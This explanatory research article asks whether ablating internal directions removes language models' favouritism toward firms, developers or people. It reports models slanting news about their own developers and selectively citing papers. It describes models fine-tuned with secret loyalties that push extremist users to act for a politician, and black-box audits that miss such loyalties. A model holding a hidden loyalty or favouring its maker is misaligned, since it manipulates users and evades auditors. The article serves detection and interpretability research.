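# Removing the internal directions behind a language model's favouritism toward an entity: does the behaviour go away?

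## What does it mean to ablate a direction tied to a favoured entity?

Researchers ablate a direction to test whether a language model's behaviour depends on it. They find a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with some property, delete that pattern while the model runs, and check whether the behaviour changes. Here the property is special status. Some models treat one firm, developer or person better than comparable others, and researchers test whether deleting the pattern that goes with that status ends the better treatment.

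Suppose a company uses a language model as a purchasing assistant. The assistant reads quotes for industrial pumps from two invented suppliers, Arden and Belmont, and recommends one. Arden's pump costs a little less, and Belmont's has a longer warranty. The company then swaps the specifications between the names and asks again. It does this for 200 pairs of quotes, listing each name first half the time. If the assistant judged only the specifications, it would recommend each name equally often. Instead, it recommends Arden in 62 percent of the runs and Belmont in 38 percent. Arden is the favoured entity, meaning the party that the model treats better than comparable parties. The favouritism gap is the difference between how the model treats the favoured entity and how it treats matched controls in otherwise identical cases. Here the control is Belmont, and the gap is 24 percentage points.

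It matters that the quotes are close, because a name may decide a near-tie but have almost no effect otherwise. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a study of product recommendations, combined real and fictional brand names with good and bad specifications. When the fictional brand had the better specifications, the model picked the real one only 1.7 to 4.6 percent of the time.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

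Software first splits the prompt, including the quotes, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has two parts. The attention part copies information between token positions, so a price mentioned early in the prompt can reach the position where the answer forms. The other part, a small network called an MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. In the purchasing case, this step gives "Arden" a higher or lower probability than "Belmont".

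A layer adds its output to a running vector and leaves the rest of that vector in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. There is one at every token position, and its value after layer ℓ is a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector, and a_k and m_k are the vectors added by the attention and MLP of layer k. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, so it can hold many kinds of information at once.

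At the token "Arden", the residual stream might encode that Arden is a company, that it makes pumps, and perhaps something about its reputation. Later layers can copy some of this to the final position. Layers pass information to each other only through the stream, so if the model has learned to treat Arden as special, the stream must carry that too.

### Directions, probes and steering

A direction is a unit vector with as many coordinates as the residual stream. The amount of a direction v in an activation h is the projection v·h, a single number. Researchers work with directions because the stream's individual coordinates have no special role in its arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A property can therefore lie along any direction in the space,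 including one that combines many coordinates.

The idea that a property lies along a single line is an assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, reports good support for it for some concepts, but also lists counterexamples, including features shared across several interacting subspaces. Nobody can say in advance whether favour towards a supplier will lie along a single line.

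Researchers usually find a direction by taking a difference in means. They run many prompts that mention Arden and average the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position. They then do the same for identical prompts with other suppliers' names in Arden's place, and subtract one average from the other. The result will contain any special status that Arden has, along with the rest of what the model has learned about Arden.

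A direction can also come from a linear probe, which is a classifier or regression that predicts a property from activations using a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates plus a constant. In the purchasing case, a probe might use the activations just after the model has read a quote to predict how often the model goes on to recommend that supplier. The probe's weights, scaled to length one, are the direction.

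Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, built a similar probe for preferences between tasks, which are related to favouritism between entities but not the same thing. They had the open models Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which task to carry out from pairs drawn from a pool of 6,000. From these choices, they calculated how strongly each model preferred each task. A linear probe on Gemma's residual stream then predicted the scores of new tasks with a correlation of about 0.87, or about 0.83 when the new tasks came from a topic left out of the probe's training data. A probe on the output of a separate text-encoding model, which had access to the tasks' content but not to Gemma's activations, did worse. This makes it less likely that the Gemma probe was detecting only what the tasks were about.

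Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. For the pumps, a researcher would add some of the Arden direction to the stream at Belmont's tokens and see whether the model starts choosing Belmont. Gilg and colleagues did the equivalent with pairs of tasks, adding their direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's. They ran every pair in both orders. Across the range of strengths they tried, Gemma's rate of choosing the steered task went from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. The largest vector they added was only 6 percent of the stream's average length, and a random direction at the same strength had no effect.

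### Readable, sufficient and necessary

The hypothesis is that some direction in the residual stream carries Arden's special status and that the model's choices depend on that direction. People often treat evidence for the first part as evidence for the second, so it helps to separate three claims. The first is that Arden's status can be read from the activations. The second is that pushing along the direction is sufficient to change the model's choices. The third is that the direction is necessary, meaning that the favouritism stops once the direction is removed.

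A successful probe is evidence only that the status is readable. Barez and colleagues explain that a probe may succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property, and that even when it detects the property itself, later layers may never use it. The stream can hold information left over from earlier processing that doesn't affect the output.

*LoyalLens*, a small software project by the developer 2vane, looks for secret loyalties, which are undisclosed dispositions, deliberately trained into a model, to advance one party's interests. It compares a loyal model with a control whose training data differ by only about 120 answer tokens. A linear probe told the two models apart perfectly, even on prompts that never mention the favoured party. But the project removes nothing from the loyal model, so it does not show whether the loyal behaviour depends on the direction the probe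 found.

Steering goes further, since it changes what the model does. If adding the Arden direction at Belmont's tokens makes Belmont win, the direction is enough to produce favour at that strength, but perhaps not at the strengths that occur in normal use. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested a feature inside the small open model Gemma 2 that earlier researchers had linked to unfamiliar names. Pushing the feature hard made the model decline 79 percent of questions about unfamiliar entities, up from 33 percent. They then set the feature at a single token, the last one in the entity's name. A value near the top of the feature's ordinary range moved the rate by 1.5 points, which could easily be noise, while a value beyond anything the feature reaches on ordinary prompts moved it by 12. A hard enough push can apparently set off computations that the feature never triggers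 in normal use.

A fairer test of sufficiency uses a value that occurs in practice. The researcher records how much of the direction is present when the model reads Arden's quote, writes that amount into the stream when the model reads Belmont's, and measures how much of Arden's advantage Belmont gains. Copying Belmont's value into Arden's run removes whatever was specific to Arden along that direction. The two copies may give different results.

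Writing a direction in and taking it out need not have equally large effects. Che and Li tested both on directions that separate entities a model knows from entities it does not. Llama 3.1 8B declined questions about unknown entities about 45 percentage points more often than questions about known ones. Writing the "unknown" value into prompts about known entities reproduced 89 percent of that difference, but writing the "known" value into prompts about unknown entities removed only 7 percent of it. In Gemma 2, the first intervention reproduced 27 percent of the difference and the second removed 61 percent. Declining to answer is not favouritism, but favouritism could show the same pattern. For example, writing a direction in could give Belmont nearly all of Arden's advantage, even if taking it out barely reduced Arden's lead.

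The Llama edit changed only one layer and one token, so the same information may have reached the answer by another route. In a separate check with a direction for refusing instructions, Che and Li found that zeroing it at one layer and token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it at every layer and position lowered them by 45. A description of an ablation experiment is therefore incomplete unless it includes where the direction was removed.

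### Taking the direction away

Of the three claims, necessity bears most directly on the hypothesis, and only ablation addresses it. Ablation shows whether the model's choices depend on the direction by running the model without that direction, whereas probing leaves the model unchanged and steering adds something to it.

Directional ablation removes the component of a model's activations along a chosen direction and leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged. Researchers can do this while the model runs or by making an equivalent change to its weights. Concept erasure methods change a model's representations so that a given class of predictors can no longer recover a stated property. One such method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose et al., 2023), edits the activations so that no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept in them, while changing them as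 little as possible on average.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran a similar experiment on hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, with an applicant's race and gender in place of the supplier's name. They used a variant called affine editing, which sets the component along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages instead of zeroing it. In the pump example, this would give every supplier the same intermediate component along the Arden direction.

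Suppose the researcher removes the Arden direction and runs the 200 pairs of quotes again. The gap might close, shrink from 24 points to 15, or stay the same. Even a large drop needs to be compared with the effect of removing a random direction, because deleting any part of a model's activations may disturb its choices. If removing a random direction shrinks the gap just as much, the effect is not specific to the Arden direction.

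Suppose instead that the gap stays at 24 points. The model may never have used the direction, or it may now be relying on other encodings of the same status. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates the second possibility with a two-coordinate vector, (y, y), that stores the same yes-or-no fact y twice. If a probe reads the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a newly trained one recovers the fact from the second coordinate with no loss. Jiang found the same thing in small sequence models trained on formal tasks. In one that tracked whether a string of bits held an odd or even number of ones, a new probe scored 0.988 after the ablation, compared with 0.987 before it. Information is redundantly encoded when several directions, layers or token positions hold it at once, and removing one copy leaves the others. An unchanged gap is therefore weak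 evidence that Arden's status plays no part in the choices.

Removing the Arden direction could also impair the model's ability to understand prices or tell one company from another, if the direction overlaps with what the model uses for those tasks. An assistant that can no longer read the quotes and picks at random would also have a favouritism gap of zero. The same runs therefore have to include some pairs in which one pump is plainly better, to check that the assistant still recommends it.

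## Do language models favour particular firms, developers or people?

An ablation experiment can test whether favouritism goes away only if the model shows favouritism to begin with. The 24-point gap in the pump example is fictional, but researchers have measured gaps in real models ranging from zero to nearly total, depending on the entity, the task and the wording of the prompt. They measured only behaviour and did not remove any internal directions.

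### Models and their own developers

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models respond more leniently to bad news about the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and put them to 21 models, three from each company, using 25 prompt templates. The templates include a request for a summary and questions about whether the article is accurate, how it reflects on the company's chief executive, and whether the user should boycott the company. Judge models scored each answer from 1 to 5 on content, language and completeness, without being told which model had written it. Higher scores meant the answer was more favourable to the company. Finke and Casper averaged the three scores, and had publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis before the main experiment.

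The analysis compares Grok's scores on stories about its developer, xAI, and on other stories with the scores that other companies' models give the same stories. Grok's scores alone would not be enough, because xAI's scandals may be worse than the others. For example, Grok might average 3.2 on xAI stories and 3.0 on the rest, while the other models average 2.6 and 3.0. Grok would then score xAI stories 0.2 higher than the rest and the other models would score them 0.4 lower, so Grok would favour xAI by 0.6 points relative to the other models. Dividing by the scale's four-point range gives a partiality of 0.15. A model that always gave its own company the most favourable answer and other companies the least favourable would have a partiality of 1.

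In full, the statistical model for a score is:

Y = μ + α_i + β_j + γ_k + ν_t + θ_c·χ + ε

Here μ is the overall average, and the next four terms adjust for the model that answered, the story, the judge and the template. The term χ is ½ if the story is about the answering model's own company and −½ otherwise, so θ_c measures the partiality of company c's models. The last term, ε, is noise. Finke and Casper shuffled the unexplained part of the scores a million times, refitting the statistical model each time, to see how large θ_c could get by chance.

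| Company | Partiality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four effects are too consistent to be chance (p < 10⁻⁵), but they are small. OpenAI's is about a seventh of a point on the five-point scale, too little to notice in a single conversation. Correcting for what each model could have known at the end of its training barely changed the estimates. The judges showed no partiality toward their own companies, although models acting as judges sometimes favour their own outputs.

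Among the four companies with an effect, individual models ranged from 0.183 for Grok 4.20 to 0.031 for GPT-5.5. Each company's newest model was its least partial, though xAI's tied with another of its models. Newer models may be fairer, or they may only appear so because they are better at detecting tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes wrote that a prompt looked like a test.

A keyword search also found doubts about whether a news story was real in 22 percent of Anthropic's models' answers about Anthropic, compared with 9 percent of their answers about other companies. Some of the partiality may therefore come from extra scepticism toward bad news about Anthropic, and removing a direction for warmth toward the company could leave that scepticism in place.

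Finke and Casper do not know what causes the effect. A developer may have trained for it deliberately, or it may have arisen by accident, for example from training data that included employees' writing about their company. The model may also have come to protect its developer's reputation without anyone intending it.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) changed only the company named in a question. In one test, the user is thinking of investing in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. An investor might reasonably want the answer to reflect the company, so Betley and colleagues ran a second test in which the company is barely relevant to the question. The user quotes a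 tweet that criticises language models and tags a company at the end, then asks how likely it is that any company will reach artificial general intelligence with such models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favoured Anthropic.

A model can also favour a company through the evidence it cites. In a third test, the user has an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asks only for research papers on how much interesting work matters. One well-known paper suggests that people can make a dull job more meaningful by reshaping it. Claude Fable 5 cited this paper in 50 percent of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15 percent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as more supportive of leaving when the offer came from Anthropic. Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55 percent of its answers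 when the offer came from Anthropic. Most other models mentioned one less than 1 percent of the time.

Betley and colleagues also asked coding agents to pick the best of four answers, all written by one model but labelled with the names of different models. On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer with the Claude Opus 3 label 37 percent of the time and the one with the GPT-4o label 26 percent of the time. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on everyday instructions but not on the proofs. Both agents also preferred the labels of more capable models, so part of the apparent favouritism could be a belief about quality. Betley and colleagues checked this by asking for capability ratings, which did not match the agents' choices between the Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o labels.

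In both studies, Claude models favoured Anthropic and Google's models did not favour Google. The results for OpenAI mostly differ, perhaps because an effect as small as 0.036 is easy to miss. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so their results do not rank developers fairly.

Larger gaps appear when models are asked to recommend an AI assistant. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) asked 102 models short questions about brands. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92 percent of their answers about AI assistants, and other labs' models recommended it in 15 percent. But models did not favour their developers' other products. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other labs' models did. If a model does treat its developer as special, it apparently does not extend that treatment to everything the developer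 sells.

### Brands and publications

Language models can choose a well-known brand every time when the products are otherwise identical. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou gave three models sets of ten skincare products with the same price, rating and description. One product in each set had a real brand name and the other nine had invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. Chu and Hou then paired the real brand with one invented brand and raised the invented brand's rating. The models chose the invented brand half the time when its rating was about 0.075 stars higher.

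Claude Sonnet favoured the real brand more than the other models did. At the smallest rating advantage that Chu and Hou tested, the invented brand won 22 percent of the time with Claude, 83 percent with Gemini 3 Flash and 92 percent with GPT-4o-mini. Across all their conditions, brand explained 1.2 percent of the variation in rankings, while ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4 percent. Ablating a brand direction may therefore seem much more effective when the products are identical apart from brand than when they also differ in other ways, where it may seem useless.

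Fame does not fully explain which brands models favour. Parikh found that models usually name Nike when asked for a running shoe brand, but recommend Brooks when asked for advice. In 26 of 42 product categories, the brand that models recommend most often differs from the one they name most often.

To find out where these picks come from, Parikh studied three series of open models whose developers had released a version after each stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to continue text. After this stage, the models already leaned toward the recommended brand when a sentence was phrased as advice. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions, mostly left the pick unchanged. Preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better, raised the probability of picking the recommended brand over the famous one by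 11 to 24 percentage points.

The preference data for one series contained almost no examples of these choices. Parikh searched its 260,000 pairs for requests for advice in the affected categories and found only three in which the better answer named the recommended brand first. Preference optimisation also changed choices unrelated to brands. When one model was asked to choose a sauce, its probability of picking pesto rose from 27 percent to 67 percent. Parikh suspects that the model being trained picks up the preferences of whichever models judged the answers. In the one series where GPT-4o alone judged the answers, preference optimisation moved picks toward GPT-4o's favourite brands by 8 points. All three series come from one lab, and one model's sampled answers changed only at a later stage, so other models may acquire their preferences differently.

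If Parikh is right, a model may recommend Brooks without giving Brooks any special status. The difference in means between Brooks and Nike would capture facts about the two companies, while the recommendation might depend on a general preference that also makes the model favour pesto. Removing that preference would change much more than which running shoes the model recommends.

Models also favour particular publications and shops. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave 12 models from six providers pairs of items with equivalent content but different sources. Many of the preferences were strong, and they depended on the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for health papers but 19 percent of the time for computer vision papers. Some of this is sensible, since a medical journal is a better guide to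 medical papers, but telling models to disregard the source mostly did not stop them.

The form of the name also affected the model's preference. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 percent of the time under its ordinary name but only 53 percent under its social media handle. A direction found with one form of a name may therefore not apply to another.

### When a line in the prompt changes the favourite

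Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models lists of good and bad words and had them write one of two names beside each word. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o put its own name beside good words and a rival's beside bad ones for at least 90 percent of the words. The preference disappeared through the API, which software uses to send prompts to a model. There the figures were 51 percent against Claude and 53 percent against Gemini, where 50 percent means no preference.

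The likely reason is that the website's hidden instructions (its system prompt) begin by telling the model that it is ChatGPT. When Lehr and colleagues added a line like this through the API, the preference returned, at 91 percent against Claude and 94 percent against Gemini. When they told GPT-4o that it was the rival, it favoured the rival on more than 99 percent of items. Telling it that it was *not* ChatGPT did not produce the same favour toward ChatGPT, so seeing the name alone does not explain the effect.

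The preference extended to companies. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google on 98 percent of items when the prompt gave its true identity, and on 10 percent when the prompt identified it as the competing model. Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted less, from 85 percent in favour of Google over OpenAI to 44 percent. The models also favoured an invented company, Ramp AI, after being told that it had trained them. For chief executives, existing reputation mattered more. Gemini favoured Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman on about 95 percent of items, whichever identity the prompt gave it.

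Word lists exaggerate the practical effect. Lehr and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate a job candidate on a seven-point scale. As ChatGPT, it gave 5.17 to a candidate who had praised GPT and 4.98 to one who had praised Gemini. As Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. The candidate who had praised the model's current identity scored higher each time, but only by 0.19 and 0.07 points.

GPT-4o's favour toward OpenAI in these tests cannot depend only on what it knows about OpenAI, because one line of text was enough to turn that favour toward Google. The model seems to associate good things with whichever company the prompt names as its maker. If an internal direction encodes this association, the direction may be much the same for OpenAI, Google and Ramp AI. Finke and Casper's templates don't tell the model who it is, so the partiality they found may not depend on the model being told this.

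Other cues can also change which entity a model favours. In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026), a model named global suppliers when asked in English, but named a local supplier in every run when asked in the local language.

In a widely reported case from July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up the opinions of the company's owner, Elon Musk, before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked the model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and watched it search the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed the behaviour with a question about colonising Mars. Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok to do this. Changing "who do you support" to "who should one support" produced different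 searches and a long comparison of both sides.

According to xAI, the model's reasoning was that an AI has no opinions but that, as xAI's model, it should search for what the company or Musk had said. The company added an instruction to the prompt requiring independent analysis. An ablation test of this behaviour would need to cover the model's reasoning before the search as well as its final answer, because once the search adds Musk's posts to the context, they can influence the answer as ordinary text.

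Fortune (2025) reported an earlier incident in February 2025, in which someone at xAI had added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. This favouritism came from a line that anyone could read and delete, without searching for an internal direction.

### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is harder to find because whoever put it into the model wants to hide it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) calls the beneficiary the "principal", which here means the favoured entity. An openly documented commitment to a developer is not a secret loyalty, because operators, auditors and users can learn of it. Under the definition in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the same work, someone must also have caused the loyalty intentionally. That would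 exclude Grok's searches for Musk's views if xAI is right that they were unintended.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to have a loyalty of this kind to test ways of detecting it. Models deliberately trained to have a known trait for such tests are called model organisms. The researchers fine-tuned the open model Qwen-2.5-Instruct at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The resulting models favour one politician. They encourage users who hold extreme views to act on them when doing so would help that politician, and otherwise behave like normal assistants.

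The loyal behaviour appeared in about 70 percent of new conversations that met the condition, at every model size. With a different politician in the same role, it appeared in at most 1 of 100 conversations, a favouritism gap of about 69 points. With the right politician but a user whose views did not meet the condition, it appeared in 1.5 to 2.5 percent of conversations. On ordinary conversations, the models' output probabilities stayed very close to those of the original Qwen models.

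Lamerton and Roger then ran black-box audits, in which the auditor can see a model's outputs but not its activations. In some techniques, the auditor asks the model directly about a hidden loyalty or writes the opening of its answer. In others, the model writes both the user's side of the conversation and its own. None of the five techniques detected the loyalty when the auditor did not know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew the condition that activates it. When the auditor knew the name, the highest detection rate was 17 percent, from questioning the 7-billion-parameter model directly. The exact rates are uncertain because they collected only 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge.

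A model can also give loyal-looking answers without being loyal. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditing agent. When Petri had both the name and the condition, even the smallest original Qwen model, which had no loyalty training, gave such answers in 70 percent of audits. A separate test of the 7-billion-parameter loyal model used other politicians as a control. The techniques elicited the behaviour 18 percent of the time for the favoured politician and 4 to 8 percent for four others. Lamerton and Roger left methods that examine a model's activations to future work.

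### What ablation would have to remove

These cases differ in when the favouritism appears, which affects how a researcher would look for its direction. Favouritism is diffuse if it appears across many ordinary prompts, as with well-known brands and probably with the developers in Finke and Casper's study. Examples are easy to collect because any prompt that mentions the entity can be used. But the gap may be only a few points, and the favouritism may depend on a general representation of quality or reputation that the model applies to many companies. In the pump example, removing that representation could change how the assistant treats Belmont as well as Arden.

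Cue-dependent favouritism appears when something in the prompt makes the entity relevant, such as a line that gives the model an identity. Suppose the assistant favours Arden only when its system prompt says that Arden built it. A direction found using prompts without that line would contain facts about Arden but none of the favour. The researcher should compare the same quotes with and without the line for several companies. If removing the resulting direction also stops the assistant from favouring Belmont when the prompt says Belmont built it, the direction represents something like "the company that made me". If removing it stops only the favouritism toward Arden, the direction is probably more specific to that company.

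Trigger-dependent favouritism appears only under a particular condition, as in Lamerton and Roger's models. Suppose the assistant favours Arden only when an order is for delivery to a certain port. On other orders, the residual stream may not represent the favouritism at all, so a researcher who doesn't know about the port has no examples of it to average. A researcher who does know could still find a direction that represents the port instead of the favouritism. Removing that direction would stop the favouritism because the model could no longer detect the port, but the association with Arden would remain in the model.

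*A research agenda for secret loyalties* proposes checking whether a model gives one entity "special action-guiding status" relative to controls. It warns that this status may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge of the entity, and that there may be less of it to detect if the loyalty is built on a direct association between a trigger and a response.

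## How can special status be told apart from ordinary knowledge of an entity?

A purchasing assistant needs some information about a supplier even to treat it fairly. It has to recognise the name, match it to the right quote and perhaps recall what the firm makes. If the assistant also treats the firm as special, that special status is represented in the same residual stream as the other information about the firm, often at the same tokens. A researcher needs to find a direction that represents the special status and little else before trying to remove it.

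### What a difference in means picks up

The usual candidate is the difference in means. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, write it as:

v = (1/|A⁺|) Σ a⁺ − (1/|A⁻|) Σ a⁻

Here A⁺ is the set of activations from texts that have some property, and A⁻ is the set from texts that lack it. The vector v includes every average difference between the two sets, so a contrast between Arden and Belmont will include differences in their names, industries and fame, along with any favouritism toward one of them.

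Mixed directions of this kind have caused side effects in other work. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite a "happiness" vector that could make a model comply with harmful requests, and a feature for awareness of gender bias that made age bias worse when researchers steered with it. According to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the difference can also encode topic, writing style or length, and some imbalance may remain even after researchers balance the examples. The paper's method starts by comparing the target with the average of all classes in the dataset instead of a single neutral class. In the pump example, comparing Arden with the average of fifty suppliers would mostly remove Belmont's peculiarities from the difference but leave Arden's.

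The direction can also reflect the model's own answer if we sort the runs by outcome, averaging the activations from runs in which the assistant chose Arden and subtracting the average from runs in which it chose Belmont. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found a serious problem with sorting by outcome. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct pairs of statements and asked whether the first entailed or contradicted the second. The model answered "entailment" every time, so it failed on every contradiction. Yuan and Vlachos then computed the difference between late-layer activations in successful and failed runs. When they added this difference to the stream only for the contradictions, accuracy on them rose to 100 percent.

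Yuan and Vlachos's vector had captured the different answer words that went with success and failure, though it had seemed to repair the model's reasoning. When they applied the same vector to entailment problems, which the model had been solving 99.6 percent of the time, accuracy fell to 40.4 percent because the model now answered "contradiction" to many of those as well.

A direction computed from sorted purchasing runs could likewise represent little more than the model being about to write "Arden". Removing it would make the model recommend Arden less often, even when Arden's pump was plainly better. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the two sets by answer, or removing the part of the vector that directly raises or lowers the probabilities of the answer words. The researcher can also take the activations at the supplier's name, well before the model forms its answer.

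### Identity, favourability and reasons to act

The best contrast to use depends on what the researcher wants to isolate. The assistant might represent which firm Arden is, how good a firm it is, or that a gain for Arden is a reason to choose one action over another. Any of these could produce a favouritism gap, but removing each would have different consequences.

Removing Arden's identity would probably make the task impossible. The assistant has to match each supplier to its quote and name the one it recommends, so it must be able to tell the suppliers apart. Karvonen and Marks did not face this problem when they neutralised race in hiring decisions, because a fair decision about an applicant doesn't depend on race. The model could lose that information and still do the task.

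Favourability is how good the model takes the entity to be. The word tests by Lehr and colleagues measure something close to this, since the company gains nothing from the answer. Gilg and colleagues call such a representation evaluative, as when a model represents an ice cream as good, and distinguish it from a descriptive one, as when the model represents the ice cream as cold. Some favourability is deserved. If the assistant thinks well of Arden because Arden's pumps seldom fail, removing that opinion would discard information the buyer wants.

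A model can have a good opinion of an entity without treating its interests as a reason to act. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* lists three requirements for secret loyalty: a representation of who the party is, a representation of what it wants, and a disposition to advance those interests across contexts. Any capable model can infer that Arden wants more orders at higher prices, so only the disposition distinguishes a loyal model from a well-informed one.

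The essay contrasts loyalty with sentiment, using an attack called Phantom Transfer as its example. The attackers used a model that strongly favoured the United Kingdom to write answers to general questions, deleted every answer that openly referred to the country, and trained other models on the rest. Those models also came to favour the UK, and named it when asked for their favourite country. The essay describes this sentiment as a long way from the loyalty of a model that covertly works out how to advance British interests.

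Liking and loyalty usually lead to the same recommendation, but a researcher can construct cases where they don't. Suppose the prompt makes clear that an order would lose Arden money. An assistant that merely likes Arden would still tend to recommend it, while a loyal one, which treats Arden's interests as a reason to act, should send the order to Belmont.

### An interaction contrast

A researcher can look for signs in the activations of a reason to act by varying whether the supplier has anything at stake. In one kind of prompt, the assistant decides whether a supplier gets an order. In the other, it only converts the price in the supplier's quote from dollars to euros, and the supplier gains nothing either way. The instruction has to come before the quote to affect the activations at the supplier's name, because the activations at a token depend only on that token and the text before it.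 The researcher then averages the activations at the supplier's name for Arden and for Belmont in each kind of prompt.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the stream has only four coordinates and that each holds one kind of information:

| Average activation | Firm | Liking | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden, order at stake | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Belmont, order at stake | −1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Arden, nothing at stake | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
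| Belmont, nothing at stake | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With an order at stake, the difference between Arden and Belmont is (4, 1, 0, 1). Its squared length is 16 + 1 + 1 = 18, and status contributes only 1 of that, or about 6 percent. Ablating this direction would mostly remove the information about which firm is which. With nothing at stake, the difference is (4, 1, 0, 0). Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves (0, 0, 0, 1), which is status alone.

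Statisticians call this difference of differences an interaction. With h̄ for an average activation, it is:

d = (h̄_Arden,stake − h̄_Belmont,stake) − (h̄_Arden,none − h̄_Belmont,none)

Identity and liking cancel because they are the same in both tasks, and the effect of the task cancels because it is the same for both firms.

Real activations aren't simply additive. When the assistant has to choose a supplier, it may recall Arden's reviews and delivery record, which it doesn't need when converting a price. Those facts would remain after the subtraction even if Arden had no special status. The researcher can repeat the calculation for many suppliers, comparing each with the average of the others, to see how large the interaction normally is. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* similarly recommends checking whether a model reasons differently about helping and harming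 a party, and whether the asymmetry exceeds the random variation in the model's attitudes to entities in general.

The subtraction can also remove special status itself. If the assistant marks Arden as special at every mention, even while converting a price, the subtraction will remove that mark along with Arden's identity. A small interaction therefore suggests only that any special status doesn't depend on what Arden has at stake, not that there is none.

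The interaction is close to the "special action-guiding status" that Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues propose looking for. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, they argue that defenders have a place to start because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary. Only a limited number of states, companies and executives could plausibly be that beneficiary, so an auditor could compute the contrast for each of them. The search would still take a lot of work, because the auditor would need separate prompts for each candidate in which that candidate has something to gain.

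### Comparing a loyal model with a control

Comparing two models instead of two entities also cancels out ordinary knowledge. Both models know the same things about Arden, but only one has learned to favour it. 2vane built LoyalLens on this idea for Apart Research's *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (24–26 July 2026).

The two models' training data differ in about 120 answer tokens, which favour a fictional party in the loyal model's data and are neutral in the control's. A linear probe told the models apart with an AUROC of 1.00. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random example from the loyal model higher than a random one from the control, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. 2vane first got this result with a small Qwen model and then repeated it with SmolLM2-1.7B.

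LoyalLens also tries to separate liking from loyalty, using the model's choices instead of its activations. It fits the equation:

y = α + β·m + γ·c

Here y is how strongly the model favours the party's option, measured in log probabilities, m is how much the party has at stake, and c appears to be what would be given up by favouring it. The intercept α therefore measures favouritism that doesn't depend on the stakes, and the slope β measures how much the favouritism grows with them. Suppose one assistant favours Arden by 2.0 when Arden has nothing to gain and by 2.1 when it could win a large contract. Its preference for Arden hardly depends on the stakes. If another assistant's margin rises from 0 to 2.1, its preference depends on what Arden stands to gain. 2vane compares the loyal model's coefficients with the control's to remove whatever the two models share.

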